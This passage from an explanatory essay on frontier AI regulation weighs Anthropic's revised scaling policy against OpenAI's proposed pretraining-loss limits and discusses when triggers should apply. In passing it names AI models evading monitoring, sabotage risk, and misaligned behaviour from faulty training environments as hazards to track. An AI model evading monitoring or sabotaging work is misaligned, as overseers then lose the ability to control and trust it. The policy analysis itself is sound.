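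An error of a few months matters less than it would have under Anthropic's earlier policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that policy had a binary trigger that required the company to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic replaced the trigger in February 2026, mainly because it didn't want to stop alone while competitors went ahead. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside Anthropic, adds that the company had always been able to revise its commitments.

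Anthropic now plans to keep and analyze logs of all critical AI development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish reports that an outside expert has reviewed. It recommends that every developer at this threshold make a strong case that even state-backed attackers couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard if other developers don't. A false alarm would therefore burden Anthropic much less than it used to, but the company's response to a correct one would also achieve less.

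### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI has proposed limits that depend on a measurement instead of a date. In November 2026, Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

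Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

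A loss limit has an advantage over a forecast, because if progress speeds up, companies reach the limit sooner. But it works only if models with the same loss are about equally dangerous. Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss has three drawbacks as a limit.

The first objection is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss could stop the wrong model. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's internal index to o3's 149. A loss limit set between the two would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

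Post-training creates the same problem for limits on computation, such as the AI Act's presumption that a model belongs in its most closely regulated group if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Loss is a better measure in one respect, because it reflects more efficient methods as well as larger computers. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase considers it a step in the right direction for that reason. But it still measures the model before the training that produced o1 and o3.

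Regulators would also have been wrong to switch their attention entirely to post-training. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws relied on the growth of pretraining just as it might be "hitting a wall". He was right that companies were turning to reasoning, but a year later OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster, which a regulator who had stopped tracking pretraining would have missed.

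Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model assigns zero probability to some tokens that do occur, so its perplexity is infinite. A subtler trick would be to train a model to put 5 percent of its probability on meaningless tokens, then block those tokens whenever anyone uses it. Users would lose nothing, but the loss would rise by 0.051 (−ln 0.95), enough to hide about four months of progress at OpenAI's pace since February. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to check for this, though they expect some cases to be unclear.

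Kaplan also expects a loss limit to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't measure and which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favor a loss limit as part of a larger set of rules, because a standard that covers only pretraining would slow progress somewhat, and companies could extend it later.

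They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit stopped them from using those methods in new models. Once the limit rose, a company could apply all of those methods at once, which is also how gw explains OpenAI's sudden progress in 2026. Such a limit could therefore cause a trend break, so regulators would need to raise it gradually.

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first would fill the largest gap in OpenAI's proposal. Anthropic's own threshold is meant to measure the third, and tracking it would involve all the same difficulties.

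### How early a rule should take effect

Anyone who accepts the trend argument has good reason to favor narrow rules with stated triggers. If tests show how close models are to a hazard threshold and the trend shows how fast they are approaching it, governments can wait until precautions are nearly needed before requiring them, and can limit them to the few companies and abilities concerned. The drafters of the EU Code already assumed that its safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

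A trigger has to leave enough time to respond. If a safeguard takes *L* months to build, the horizon doubles every *d* months and the hazard threshold is at *H*, work has to start when the horizon reaches

*H* / 2^(*L*/*d*)

Suppose the hazard threshold is 40 hours and the safeguard takes nine months to build. Work has to start when agents reach 16 hours if the doubling time is seven months, or 7 hours if it is 3.6 months. If a government set the trigger at 16 hours and the doubling time then fell from seven months to 3.6, the safeguard would be more than four months late.

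Defenders of the surprise argument would add a margin for measurement error. AISI's cyber tests understated the best models' horizon by a factor of seven when the token budget was small. A margin of that size lowers the trigger from 7 hours to 1 hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to a one-hour horizon in February 2025, about nineteen months before GPT-6 Astra reached roughly 40 hours. A rule with that margin would have covered most leading models for well over a year before the danger arose, which is the kind of burden Narayanan objects to.

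Better testing would make much of that margin unnecessary. A regulator who requires tests with large token budgets doesn't need to allow for a sevenfold error from small budgets, and repeated tests would show when the doubling time had changed. Governments can also attach different precautions to different levels. A company might have to start building safeguards at 1 hour but restrict access only much closer to 40 hours. Anthropic suggests that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding precautions.

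Anthropic's experience with margins supports the defenders. Its first policy called for a buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model scaled up sixfold could cross a threshold. In 2024 the company reported that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It relied on rough predictions instead.

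By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had promised such a report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so this precaution no longer depended on identifying when a model crossed the threshold.

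Later that month Anthropic also stopped specifying in advance which tests would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, since a trigger stated in advance can be wrong. But it makes a rule harder to enforce, because a stated trigger lets everyone see whether a company has reached it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment.

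Governments can also prepare for strict measures without deciding when to use them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require companies to slow frontier development with little time to set up the policy, but that preparing first would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. A skeptic could support some of that preparation as a precaution while opposing a slowdown now.

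Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan prefer measures that depend less on controlling AI development. In their November 2026 essay, they urge institutional reform and say the most neglected defense against AI risks is societal resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They think how fast AI's effects arrive will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities.

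Resilience is useful even when forecasts are wrong. It also helps against developers that ignore a loss limit or have no threshold of their own, since faster software repairs protect a hospital no matter who releases the model. But organizations take time to change. A hospital that needs three years to replace its old systems has to start long before any test shows that a model can break into them, so it has to rely on a rough forecast.
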